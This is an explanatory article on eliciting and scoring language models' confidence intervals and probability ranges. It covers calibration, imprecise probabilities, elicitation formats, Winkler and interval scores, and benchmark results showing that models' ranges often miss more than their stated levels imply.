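# Asking Language Models for Confidence Intervals and Probability Ranges

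## What is a language model being asked when it is asked for a range?

A language model is a computer program that continues text. People now ask these programs questions with uncertain answers, and they can also ask how certain an answer is. The reply is usually one number, such as 80%, but it can also be a range. The word "range" can refer to two quite different things.

Suppose a user asks for the population of Montreal in 2027, with bounds that are 90% likely to contain it. The model might reply "between 1.75 and 1.95 million". This is a range on a quantity, meaning a lower and an upper bound on an unknown number, given with a stated level of confidence. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) observe in *QuantSightBench*, a test of numerical forecasting, that models like GPT-5.1 answer the Montreal question with a range even when nobody requests one.

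*Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) includes a multiple-choice question about which country hosted the 2019 Cricket World Cup, with the options England, Wales, the United Kingdom and India. England and Wales hosted it together, and both belong to the United Kingdom, so three of the four options are arguably correct. If a user asks for the lowest and highest probability the model would defend for "England", the model might reply with a range on a probability, such as "0.3 to 0.7".

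### Where the numbers come from

A prompt is the text a user supplies. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a score z for every token that could come next. It then gives each token a probability in proportion to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. Software samples a token (draws one at random according to these token probabilities), adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, a higher one makes them more even, and near zero the top-scoring token is drawn almost every time. So at ordinary temperatures the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs.

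There are several places to look for a model's confidence. The model can write it out ("80% sure"), which is called verbalized confidence. A researcher with access to the token probabilities can check how probable the answer's tokens were. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) calls this token confidence. A researcher can also run the prompt many times and count how often the same answer comes back.

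The written "80" is itself a string of tokens, and nothing in the procedure forces it to agree with the other two measures, so it often doesn't. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared written scores with the probability of the chosen option for 30 open models on eight classification tasks. Within a given setting, the correlation averaged 0.135. This doesn't mean the written score must be the wrong one, because token probabilities can also be unreliable. Kim and Kang held each answer and its verbalized confidence fixed and changed only the context in which they measured the answer's token probability. The gap between the two kinds of confidence moved by about as much as the gap itself (0.287 against 0.304, in a standard measure of calibration error).

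Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed frequency. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) defines it so that answers given with a confidence of 0.45 should be right 45 times in 100. For ranges on quantities, the matching test is coverage, the share of questions whose true value lies inside the range, so 90% ranges should contain the true value nine times in ten. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer, and calibrated confidence scores can still be useless. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated estimator that reports 0.5 for every answer when half the answers are right. Its calibration error is zero, but it does no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

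### Why one number seems too few

Ranges are of interest partly because rewording a prompt can easily change a single confidence score. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept Claude Sonnet 5's and DeepSeek Flash's answers to 99 trivia questions fixed and asked for confidence in them again using equivalent prompts. One prompt asked for the probability that the answer was right, and another asked for the probability that it was wrong. Scores shifted by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. Software that shows only answers scoring above 0.8 would have shown or withheld those answers depending on phrasing alone.

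The requested form of the reply also affects the answer. *Hearsay or Fact?*, by Jhang (2026), compared requests for one probability with requests for five weighted estimates. Asking for five estimates produced fewer answers at the extreme ends of the scale in all 15 model configurations, by 6.5 to 39.1 percentage points. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) asked models how confident they were that code they had written dealt with a particular distortion in risk prediction. The prompt told the model to reply "N/A" if the code made no attempt to avoid the distortion. In 331 cases, the model replied "N/A" when asked for a percentage but gave a level of confidence when asked for a category, even though the code and the preceding conversation were the same. The two replies were therefore inconsistent about whether the code attempted to avoid the distortion at all.

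Some checks found less instability. *Look It Up* (2025) tried two wordings of the confidence request on 100 questions with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet, and the scores correlated at 0.84 to 0.88. The wordings were similar, though, and the correlation could be high even if one of them raised every score. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence on 11 models and found that most were fairly steady when prompts were reworded. The more common fault was that the estimates barely changed when the meaning of the answer did. The instability looks real but moderate, and steadiness alone doesn't make an estimate good.

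Still, if one wording of a prompt yields 0.78 and another 0.84, "0.75 to 0.85" looks like a more honest reply than either number, though its bounds may also shift with the wording.

### One distribution or many

A range on a quantity is compatible with perfectly sharp beliefs, such as a single probability distribution over Montreal's population in 2027. A 90% range usually runs from the point with 5% of the probability below it to the point with 5% above it. It gives only those two points and omits the shape of the distribution. It also leaves 10% of the probability outside, so a true figure beyond the range, such as 2 million, would not by itself show that the range was bad. Over a hundred such questions, a 90% level implies about ten misses.

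The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out the standard model of a probability range, in which a set of probability functions, known as a credal set, represents the belief instead of a single distribution. The set is like a committee whose members each assign a precise probability to "England". The lower probability is the lowest on the committee, and the upper probability is the highest. A reply of 0.3 to 0.7 then means that no single number in that range represents the belief.

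A probability range, such as 0.3 to 0.7 for the answer "England", has no stated confidence level. It also can't contain the truth the way a range for a population can contain the actual figure. "England" is either correct or incorrect, so the outcome is 1 or 0, and both lie outside the range. Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true value, therefore can't be used to evaluate such ranges.

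The scale of an answer does not reliably show whether a range is on a quantity or on a probability. "What share of Montreal's residents will be over 65 in 2027?" has an answer between 0 and 1, but a census can measure that share, so bounds on it form a range on a quantity.

### Ignorance and indifference

The argument for giving a range of probabilities is that a single number doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose two models each give a 50% probability that a coin will land heads, one because about half of a hundred recorded tosses were heads, and the other because it has no information favoring either side. Philosophers call the first attitude indifference and the second ignorance. On the imprecise view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the coin with the record gets the single value 0.5 and the unknown coin gets the whole range from 0 to 1.

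This reflects a distinction between the balance of evidence, which is the direction it points, and its weight, which is how much of it there is. The two coins have the same balance but very different weights. Yang and colleagues apply this distinction to the cricket question. Two models may both find England and Wales equally likely, one with narrow ranges around that judgment and the other with wide ones. A model with full knowledge of the tournament can give narrow ranges, because England and Wales were joint hosts and the question forces a choice. More facts about cricket should shrink the wide ranges, but they would not remove the uncertainty that comes from having to choose between joint hosts.

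Defenders of single probabilities have a good reply: the weight of evidence shows up in how far a probability moves when new evidence arrives. If every possible bias of the unknown coin is treated as equally likely, the probability of heads is 1/2, and a single toss that lands heads raises it to 2/3. After 50 heads in 100 tosses, the probability is again 1/2, but one more head raises it only to 52/103, about 0.505. So a single probability of 50%, given with a statement of how easily it would move, provides much of the information the range was supposed to add. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but objects that it does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the familiar coin, since the two bets have the same expected value.

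Other cases are harder for sharpness, the view that a rational degree of belief is a single number. In an example from the philosopher Adam Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste from a bag, and the question is how probable it is that the next object is toothpaste. No particular number seems right. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* nevertheless defends sharpness even in this case.

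The width of a range is also an unreliable measure of ignorance. If two equally reliable witnesses disagree about a coin, one reporting a bias toward heads and the other toward tails, the range may be wide even though there is plenty of evidence. A language model's range could likewise be wide because sources in its training text conflict.

### What a reported range might be

The discussion so far describes what a range would mean if an ideal reasoner gave it. What a language model's two numbers represent is an empirical question, and there are at least four possible interpretations.

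The most natural reading is that the range summarizes the model's distribution. The model has, or behaves as though it has, a spread of possibilities for Montreal, and the bounds describe that spread. On this reading, the range should reflect what the model has information about, and it should widen when the user asks for 99% instead of 90%.

A second possibility is a forecast of how much the model's own answers would vary if the prompt were rerun or reworded. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show that a model's repeated answers can differ widely from the distribution it describes. They gave GPT-4o a target of 70% A and 30% B and told it to draw one answer per call. It returned A in all 200 calls, but when they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 0.70 and 0.30. A higher temperature would not have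 fixed this. With a gap of 14 between the top two scores, as on some of their targets, restoring a 70/30 split would require a temperature near 17, and the interface allowed at most 2.

That description is weak evidence of knowledge, since the prompt had already stated the target. Their survey experiment is stronger evidence. Jang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's output with real American answers to 100 opinion questions, using a distance that runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1. When asked directly for the distribution of answers, GPT-4o gave one that was 0.22 from the real one. The pooled replies of simulated respondents were 0.46 away, and in 57% of the respondent-question pairs they reran, the model gave the same reply all 50 times. GPT-4o is an old model by now, but *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports the same tendency in most general-purpose models and the reverse in models built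 to imitate human behavior. A model's range could therefore be a good summary of what is likely in the world but a very poor forecast of the model's own next ten answers.

The range might also express an imprecise belief, with no single probability behind it. This is different from a belief that has an exact value the prompt fails to elicit, because a better prompt would narrow the range only if there were an exact value to find. Mahtani (2016) argues in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour* that an agent whose attitude is a range will bet in unstable and unpredictable ways, so we should expect some drift between runs if the belief is imprecise, and unsteady answers would not count against this reading.

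The deflationary reading is that a range is a conventional phrase that sounds cautious. Ulmer and colleagues review research showing that people hedge out of politeness or to limit blame, round to multiples of 5, and offer ranges like "60% to 70%" to signal that an estimate is loose. Models learn from text full of such habits. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, criticism, approval and even irrelevant remarks placed before a question all raised stated confidence and weakened its link to token probabilities, which fits this reading.

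The best evidence that a model's stated confidence is more than tone comes from Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf, and the outcomes of social science experiments. Some prompts asked for probabilities and others for decisions or bets. From some of the replies, they inferred a single degree of belief for each case, then used it to predict the other replies. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked outcomes correctly 80% to 95% of the time, and stated probabilities were fairly good measures of the inferred belief.

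Smolin and Wilder's result is also slight evidence against imprecise belief, because allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement. But they asked for single probabilities, categories and choices, and a second number might appear only when the prompt requests a lower and an upper bound.

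## How are ranges requested, and how are they scored?

The simplest way to request a range for a quantity is to set a confidence level and ask for two numbers. For a 90% range, *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs* (Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) asks the model for a lower bound with a 5% chance that the right answer is below it, and an upper bound with a 5% chance that the right answer is above it. Psychologists use much the same request to study overprecision in people, which means giving ranges that are too narrow for the stated level. Bahaj and colleagues set the level themselves instead of letting the model choose it because developers train models to follow instructions, not to examine their own knowledge.

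A range is hard to test without a stated confidence level. GPT-5.1's unprompted forecast for metropolitan Montreal's population was a "plausible range" of 4.52 to 4.96 million, but there is no agreed rate at which a "plausible" range should miss the true value. Including the level in the prompt also changes the ranges a model gives. GPT-5.4's ranges contained the true value 75% of the time when Qin and Andriushchenko included "90%" in their prompt, and 68% of the time when they left it out.

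### Other formats and their side effects

In Qin and Andriushchenko's own format, the model gives a lower bound, a median and an upper bound, in that order. The median has half the probability on each side, so its position between the bounds shows whether the range is lopsided. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, put the best estimate first. In one of their prompts, the model estimates what percentage of Germans are extremely high in conscientiousness, then gives a lower and an upper bound at 95%. The model has already written its estimate when it produces the bounds, so it may set them a little below and above that estimate instead of considering how low or high the answer could be.

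Fermi questions call for a rough order of magnitude, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania (about 10^13). For these questions, *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked for two whole-number exponents, so "12 and 14" means a range from 10^12 to 10^14. The format avoids long strings of zeros, but it is coarse. If a model gives the exponent 12 a probability of 25%, 13 a probability of 60%, and 14 a probability of 15%, the range from 12 to 13 holds only 85%. An honest 90% range then has to run from 12 to 14, which holds 100%. Whole-number exponents therefore push an honest model's coverage above the stated level, so they can't explain coverage that falls below it.

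A model can also describe its whole distribution. In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) told models to choose a normal, lognormal or beta distribution and give its parameters. If the reply is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the 90% range runs from μ − 1.645σ to μ + 1.645σ, and a different multiplier gives any other level. Ranges calculated this way are always consistent with each other, whereas a model asked for each range separately might give a 95% range narrower than its 90% range.

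A normal distribution is symmetric, though, so its range can extend below zero even when the quantity can't be negative. If a model estimates that the average startup in some group has raised $3.5 million, with a standard deviation of $3 million, its 90% range runs from −$1.4 million to $8.4 million. A lognormal distribution avoids this because its bounds, exp(μ ± 1.645σ), are always positive. But its parameters are on a logarithmic scale, so Renda and colleagues have to warn in their prompt that μ = 30 gives a median of about $10 trillion, not $30.

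None of the standard shapes fits a probability distribution with two peaks. If a question about Montreal's population could mean the city or the metropolitan area, a model might put most of its probability near 1.8 million and near 4.8 million, and almost none in between. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) rules out named distributions partly for this reason and uses quantiles, which are the values below which given shares of the probability lie. Quantiles can describe a lopsided distribution, but a single range that covers both peaks must still include the unlikely values between them.

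These choices may not matter much in practice. Renda and colleagues compared named parameters, five quantiles, and a mean with a standard deviation, using o4-mini and GPT-4o, and found no consequential difference in performance.

A more obvious worry is that other numbers in the prompt will influence the range. The lognormal instructions in *OPENESTIMATE* describe values of σ from 0.2 to 1.0 as typical. A model that stays inside those limits can't give a 90% range that extends beyond about five times the median, even when a wider range is warranted. Bahaj and colleagues deliberately added suggested ranges to the prompt, with a warning that they might be wrong. When the suggestion cited a textbook, GPT-4o-mini's average coverage rose from 18% to 45% on questions about company finances and fell from 68% to 64% on general-knowledge questions. The suggestions clearly affected the model's ranges,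 but they were random ranges around the right answer, so the rise on finance questions mixes the effect of useful information with anchoring (being drawn toward a number merely because it is there).

Some prompts also tell models when to widen their ranges. Bahaj and colleagues told models to move the bounds further apart when unsure, and Qin and Andriushchenko told them to use wide ranges if a news search found nothing relevant. A wide range after such an instruction could reflect the model's lack of knowledge, its compliance with the instruction, or both.

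In any of the formats, a model can also confuse uncertainty about an average with variation among individuals. A range for the average height of a country's men should reflect uncertainty about that average, which might be 2 or 3 centimeters. Individual heights vary much more, with a standard deviation of around 7 centimeters, so a model that reported this spread would look far less certain about the average than it was. To prevent this, Renda and colleagues explain the distinction in their prompts.

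### Coverage and width

Coverage is the share of questions with l ≤ y ≤ u, where l and u are the bounds and y is the true value. It can depend on which replies are counted. In Hobor and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro gave no usable range for 21.5% of questions at its lowest reasoning setting, but gave one for every question at its highest. The questions it did answer at the low setting tended to be easier, so comparing the two settings directly would make the low one look better than it is.

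Coverage does not measure how informative the ranges are. A model that answered every question with "between minus infinity and infinity" would have 100% coverage. It could get exactly 90% by giving infinite ranges for nine questions in ten and, for the rest, ranges so narrow that they miss the answer.

Width, u − l, has the opposite fault, because a range with identical bounds has the best possible width, zero, but will almost always be wrong. Widths in different units also need a common scale, and researchers have chosen different ones. For a range from 100 to 200, with a best estimate of 150 and a true value of 230, Hobor and colleagues would divide by the estimate and get 0.67. Bahaj and colleagues would divide by the larger bound and get 0.50, and Qin and Andriushchenko would divide by the true value and get 0.43. Their "relative widths" therefore can't be compared across studies. Bahaj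 and colleagues' version also barely distinguishes between very wide ranges. For positive bounds it is always below 1, so "1 to 1,000" scores 0.999 and "1 to 1,000,000" scores only slightly more.

### The Winkler score

The Winkler score, from a 1972 paper by the statistician Robert Winkler, combines width and accuracy in one number. For a range with stated level 1 − α, it is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0).

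The first term is the width of the range, and the second and third penalize true values that fall below and above it, respectively. At most one penalty applies, and lower scores are better. At the 90% level α is 0.1, so each unit by which a range misses the true value adds 20 to the score.

| Range | True value | Width | Charge for missing | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 to 200 | 150 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
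| 50 to 300 | 150 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| 100 to 200 | 230 | 100 | 20 × 30 = 600 | 700 |
| 50 to 300 | 230 | 250 | 0 | 250 |

Which range is better depends on how likely each value is. Suppose 150 and 230 are the only possible values, and 230 has probability p. The narrow range then has an expected score of 100 + 600p, and the wide range always scores 250. Lower scores are better, so the narrow range is better when p is below 25%.

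Raising the upper bound by one small unit always adds one unit of width, but it reduces the penalty by 20 units if the true value lies above the bound. If the forecaster thinks there is an 8% chance of that, the expected reduction is 20 × 0.08 = 1.6 units, so raising the bound is worthwhile. If the chance is only 3%, the expected reduction is 0.6 units, and the forecaster would do better to lower the bound. The expected reduction equals the added width when the chance is 5%.

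The same argument works for any α. The expected score changes with u at the rate 1 − (2/α) × P(y > u), which is zero when P(y > u) = α/2. The best upper bound is therefore the 1 − α/2 quantile of the forecaster's distribution, and by symmetry the best lower bound is the α/2 quantile. This holds even if the distribution is not bell-shaped. Statisticians call such a score proper, meaning that forecasters cannot expect to improve it by reporting something other than their real beliefs.

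The Winkler score assumes that a "90% range" leaves 5% on each side, but many prompts don't say so. Suppose a waiting time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 days. The shortest range holding 90% of the probability runs from 0 to 23 days, so all the misses fall above it. The range between the 5% and 95% quantiles runs from about half a day to 30 days. Both have 90% coverage, but their expected Winkler scores are about 43 and 40. A model that gave the first range could follow the prompt and still score slightly worse, which is a good reason to define the bounds separately, as Bahaj and colleagues did.

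Scores at different confidence levels aren't comparable, because the penalty for each unit by which a range misses the answer rises from 20 at 90% to 40 at 95% and 200 at 99%. On Epstein and colleagues' questions, GPT-4o-mini's average score rose from 28 at the 90% level to 238 at 99%. The higher penalty alone would produce roughly that increase if the model gave the same ranges at both levels.

### Scoring on a logarithmic scale

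Averaging Winkler scores over unlike questions is also a problem, because one question with a large answer can outweigh hundreds with small ones. A range 10% wide adds 20 to the total if the answer is about 200, but 200 million if it is about 2 billion. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* describes this effect in epidemic forecasts, where large places and the peaks of outbreaks dominate the average. Some epidemiologists think this is appropriate because those situations matter most for public health. But this weighting makes little sense for a test that mixes silver deficits with plane crash deaths, as Qin and Andriushchenko's does.

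They solve this by taking the logarithm of both bounds and the true value before computing the score. Width becomes ln(u/l), which depends only on the ratio of the bounds. In the example above, with a true value of 230, the range from 100 to 200 scores 0.69 + 20 × 0.14, or about 3.5, and the range from 50 to 300 scores about 1.8. Restating every figure in thousands would leave both scores unchanged. Epstein and colleagues' exponents are already base-10 logarithms, so a range from 10^12 to 10^14 has a width of 2.

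The logarithmic version is still proper. The 95% quantile of a quantity's logarithm is the logarithm of its 95% quantile, so the best range to report stays the same. But this version penalizes an error of a factor of two equally for small and large numbers. It fails for quantities that can be zero or negative, such as a company's profit or a change in temperature. Even for a positive quantity, a lower bound of zero makes the width infinite.

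### Scoring several ranges or a whole distribution

The continuous ranked probability score compares a full forecast distribution with the true value y. It is the integral of [F(x) − 1(x ≥ y)]² over all x, where F(x) is the probability the forecast gives to values up to x, and 1(x ≥ y) is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, its score is the distance between that number and y.

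When a forecast consists of a median and several ranges, the weighted interval score gives an approximation. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, define it for a median m and K ranges as

[½|y − m| + the sum of (α/2) × S over the ranges] / (K + ½),

where S is each range's Winkler score at its own α. Suppose a model gives a median of 150, a 50% range of 130 to 170, an 80% range of 110 to 190 and a 90% range of 100 to 200. If the true value is 230, the three Winkler scores are 280, 480 and 700, and the weighted score is (40 + 70 + 48 + 35)/3.5, or about 55. The result is in the units of the original quantity, so it is easy to set beside the median's plain error of 80.

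These scores can be split into a penalty for width and separate penalties for guessing too low and too high. Bracher and colleagues used this split to compare two statistical models, KCDE and SARIMA, that forecast influenza a week ahead. SARIMA's 80% ranges came closer to their target coverage, containing 88% of the outcomes while KCDE's contained all of them. KCDE still had the better weighted score, 0.25 against 0.35 percentage points, because the two models' ranges were about equally wide on average and SARIMA received larger penalties for its misses.

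Relative scores are another way to combine questions in different units, besides taking logarithms. Renda and colleagues divide a model's continuous ranked probability score by the score of a simple statistical estimate made from five real data points, so a ratio below 1 means that the model did better than the estimate. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a relative version of the weighted interval score for numerical forecasts.

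### How uncertain is a coverage figure?

Coverage is measured on a limited number of questions, so a different set would give a somewhat different result. If the questions are independent and each range has the same probability p of containing the true value, the standard error of coverage over n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n).

| Number of questions | Standard error if true coverage is 90% | Standard error if true coverage is 65% |
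|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3.0 percentage points | 4.8 percentage points |
| 500 | 1.3 percentage points | 2.1 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 percentage points | 1.5 percentage points |

Measured coverage usually falls within two standard errors of the true figure, so a perfectly calibrated model could easily show 85% or 95% coverage on 100 questions at the 90% level. With 1,000 questions, the usual range narrows to about 88% to 92%, but small differences between models are still hard to interpret. On Qin and Andriushchenko's 1,000 questions, Grok 4 had 76.4% coverage and GPT-5.4 had 75.3%, a gap smaller than the standard error of either figure. These two averages alone aren't enough to rank the models. Both models answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question would be more precise.

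Testing coverage at high confidence levels takes more questions. A model's 99% ranges should miss the correct answer about once in 100 questions, but in about a fifth of 100-question tests, a model with a true coverage of only 97% would also miss no more than once.

The formula can also understate the error. Hobor and colleagues generated their questions from templates, varying details such as country, sex and year. A model that misjudges the rate of high blood pressure in one year will probably misjudge it in the next, so 100 such questions provide less information than 100 unrelated ones. Repeating the same questions doesn't help, because it only measures how much the model's replies vary. Bahaj and colleagues report that, with their plain prompt, GPT-4o-mini's coverage on medical questions at the 90% level had a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points across repeated runs. The standard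 error from the choice of 2,058 questions is larger, at about 1.1 points.

### What average coverage hides

Coverage, like calibration, describes a set of answers, so it doesn't show whether any single range deserves 90% confidence. If a model's 90% ranges contained the truth for all of 500 easy questions and for 80% of 500 hard ones, its overall coverage would be exactly 90%, but its ranges would be too wide on the easy questions and too narrow on the hard ones. On the hard questions, users would see twice as many misses as the stated level implies.

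A model can reach the right coverage while ignoring the question, like the simulated estimator that always reports 0.5. For example, on a test of percentages whose true values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, replying "5% to 95%" every time gives 90% coverage. This strategy does poorly on the Winkler score, though, averaging about 95, while a model that knew each answer to within 5 points either way could average about 9.5.

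Breaking coverage down by type of question is useful, but grouping questions by their true values can make even a perfectly calibrated forecaster look miscalibrated. Suppose such a forecaster has the same information about a thousand quantities and gives the same range for all of them. Every answer above the upper bound is a miss, so a group containing only those answers has zero coverage. Qin and Andriushchenko grouped their results by true value and found that most models had coverage above 80% for answers between 1 and 10, and below 65% for answers above 100,000. Their groups span such different scales that this effect probably explains only part of the drop. Grouping by something known before the outcome, such as the topic or the model's own median, would avoid the problem.

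## How often do models' ranges contain the true value?

Models' ranges usually contain the true value less often than the stated confidence level implies. On Epstein and colleagues' Fermi questions, for instance, 99% ranges contained the true answer only 65% of the time. The shortfall is much larger in some tests than in others, though, and it has almost disappeared for several recent models on one kind of question.

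### Forecasts of events in the news

Qin and Andriushchenko generated 1,000 questions from news reports on events between September 2025 and January 2026. They put the questions to 11 models whose training data ended before September 2025. About a quarter of the questions concerned business, finance and technology, and the rest covered politics, transport, sports and other topics. In the main test, a model could search about 320,000 news articles from January to August 2025 before giving a 90% range.

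No model's ranges contained the true value the intended 90% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, and DeepSeek v3.2 did worst at 61.5%. The best model missed about twice as often as it should have, and the worst nearly four times as often. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, and proprietary models did better than those with downloadable weights.

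Even these figures may overstate how well the models forecast, because some of the questions were not really forecasts. Of the three examples that Qin and Andriushchenko print, at least two had answers that were public before September 2025. Developed countries agreed on a climate finance goal of $300 billion a year in November 2024, and investigators had counted 260 deaths in the Air India crash by July 2025. A model that learned such a figure in training, or finds it in a search, can give a very narrow range and still be right. Coverage was about 86% on questions where models stopped after one round of searching and about 65% where they used five. Qin and Andriushchenko think this is because models search more when a question is hard, which seems right. The drop also suggests that coverage was well below average on questions whose answers nobody could look up.

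Several models had coverage below 50% on questions with true values above 100,000. Grouping questions by their true values makes any forecaster look worse at the extremes, but the scores for this group are so bad that grouping is probably not the only cause. Gemini 3 Pro's average Winkler score on the logarithmic scale was 23.7, which mistakes about units could produce. If a model answers "2 to 3", meaning millions, when the question wants the full number, its range is too low by a factor of a million and the penalty is 20 × ln(1,000,000), or about 276. Making this mistake on 8% of the questions would add 22 to the average. The results would count these mistakes as overprecision, even though the model's uncertainty about the quantity might have been reasonable.

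### Statistics about people and companies

Hobor and colleagues asked 11 models about facts that already existed but were hard to look up. They took 100 questions from each of four data sets, which covered personality, health in the United States, health around the world, and jobs. For each question, they asked for an estimate and a 95% range. Many questions were about a narrow group, such as people of one sex in one country in a given year.

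The models' ranges contained the true value between 9% and 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. The rate was 42.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.5% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The larger models also gave more accurate estimates. Opus's median error was about 23% of the true value, and Haiku's was about 90%.

A median error of 90% is suspiciously large. Models are unlikely to be that wrong about ordinary percentages through ignorance alone, but confusing the units can easily produce such errors. If the correct answer is 20% and a model writes 0.2 instead of 20, its error is 99%. Renda and colleagues found that one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, misread units so badly that its average error was orders of magnitude larger than the other models'. Similar mistakes could explain some of the lowest coverage in Hobor and colleagues' study, though this is only a guess.

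Renda and colleagues built *OPENESTIMATE*, a test of 178 statistics about salaries, company funding and health. They filtered large data sets by up to three randomly chosen conditions to get statistics such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. Probably almost no one has published that number, but a model that knows about diabetes and body weight should be able to get close. They compared each model's distribution with an estimate from five random records of the relevant group, such as five patients or job postings.

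The models' estimates were roughly as accurate as estimates from those five records. OpenAI's o4-mini was closer to the truth than the five-record estimate for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the funding statistics and 37% of the salary statistics. These percentages depend on the data as much as on the model. Salaries for similar jobs don't differ much, so the average of five postings is a decent estimate. In startup funding, a few enormous deals dominate the average, so even a sample of 30 companies can give a badly wrong figure. That is probably why o4-mini beat the 30-record estimate about half the time for funding but only 9% of the time for salaries.

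The models' distributions were too narrow for funding and health, and too wide for salaries. Under a calibrated normal distribution, 80% of true values lie within 1.28 standard deviations of the mean. For the best models, the distance needed to include 80% ranged from 1 to 2.5 standard deviations, depending on the subject. Salaries were the clearest case of underconfidence. The models knew fairly little about average salaries, and their salary estimates compared worst with estimates based on five records, but their distributions were still wider than their errors justified.

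### Newer models and the results of experiments

The best coverage comes from a test of much newer models. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave six models economists' registered study plans, nearly all for randomized experiments, and asked them to forecast the results. For example, the models forecast how much a new pricing scheme would change the chance that a visitor to a shop buys something. Each model was tested only on results that first became public in 2026, after its training data ended. The full sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and 862 of these, from 21 papers, were recent enough to test GPT-6 Astra.

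Vivalt asked for the 10th and 90th percentiles, an 80% range. For five of the models, including Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, the ranges contained the true value between 74.7% and 82.9% of the time. Only the oldest model, GPT-5.1, fell short of 80% by more than chance could explain, at 65.3%. A true shortfall of several points would be hard to detect, because there were so few papers and forecasts for the same paper are likely to be wrong together. But coverage was well above the 9% to 44% in Hobor and colleagues' study for every model.

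Some of the improvement must come from the models or their settings, because GPT-5.1 answered the same questions as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 and had lower coverage than either. GPT-5.1's coverage was also about 15 points below the stated level in both Vivalt's test and Qin and Andriushchenko's, so its ranges seem to be consistently too narrow. Some of the improvement might also come from the subject being easy. Most effects in economics experiments are small relative to the natural variation in the outcome, so one fixed range around a typical effect would contain many of them.

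Opus 4.6's results are harder to explain that way. Its coverage was at most 5 points below the stated confidence level in Vivalt's test, but its 90% ranges on the news questions contained the true value 73.6% of the time, 16 points below. The kind of question, or the way the prompt asks for the range, evidently affects coverage too.

Forecasts of experiments can also be poorly calibrated. In *Predictive Credit* (2026), 80% ranges for the results of machine learning experiments contained between 45.8% and 53.5% of the outcomes, depending on the background information in the prompt. Coverage was 51.4% with a description alone and 49.3% with the fullest information, a difference that could be due to chance.

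### Why the results differ so much

The studies used different confidence levels, so it is easier to compare how often ranges missed with how often they should have missed.

| Study | Subject | Expected misses | Actual misses |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Vivalt | Economics experiments | 20% | 17.1% to 34.7% |
| *Predictive Credit* | Machine learning experiments | 20% | 46.5% to 54.2% |
| Qin and Andriushchenko | News events | 10% | 20.9% to 38.5% |
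| Hobor and colleagues | Population statistics | 5% | 56% to 91% |
| Epstein and colleagues | Fermi questions | 1% | 35% on average |

Limited knowledge of obscure groups can't by itself explain Hobor and colleagues' results. A forecaster who knows nothing about a percentage can answer "2% to 95%" and will usually be right, so ignorance lowers coverage only when the model doesn't widen its ranges to match.

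Some of the questions were also poorly defined. One asked what percentage of Germans are "extremely high in Conscientiousness", but the sample prompt doesn't give the score the researchers used as the cutoff for "extremely high". A model might know the distribution of personality scores in Germany very well and still give a range that misses the true value because it assumed a different cutoff, though arguably it should have given a wider range to allow for this. Many of the unusable replies in the study were requests for clarification, which seems a sensible response to such a question.

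The wording may have caused a more basic misunderstanding. The same prompt asked for "a 95% confidence interval", which in survey research refers to the error that comes from questioning a sample instead of everyone. If 20% of the 10,000 people in a survey say yes, the 95% confidence interval extends only about 0.8 percentage points either side. A model that imitated the intervals in published surveys would give very narrow ranges, because those intervals leave out the possibility that the model has misremembered the 20%. Vivalt's prompt instead asked for percentiles and told models to include both their uncertainty about the effect and the sampling error in the reported result. Nobody has tested whether this difference in wording explains the difference in coverage, but it would be easy to check by running both prompts on the same questions.

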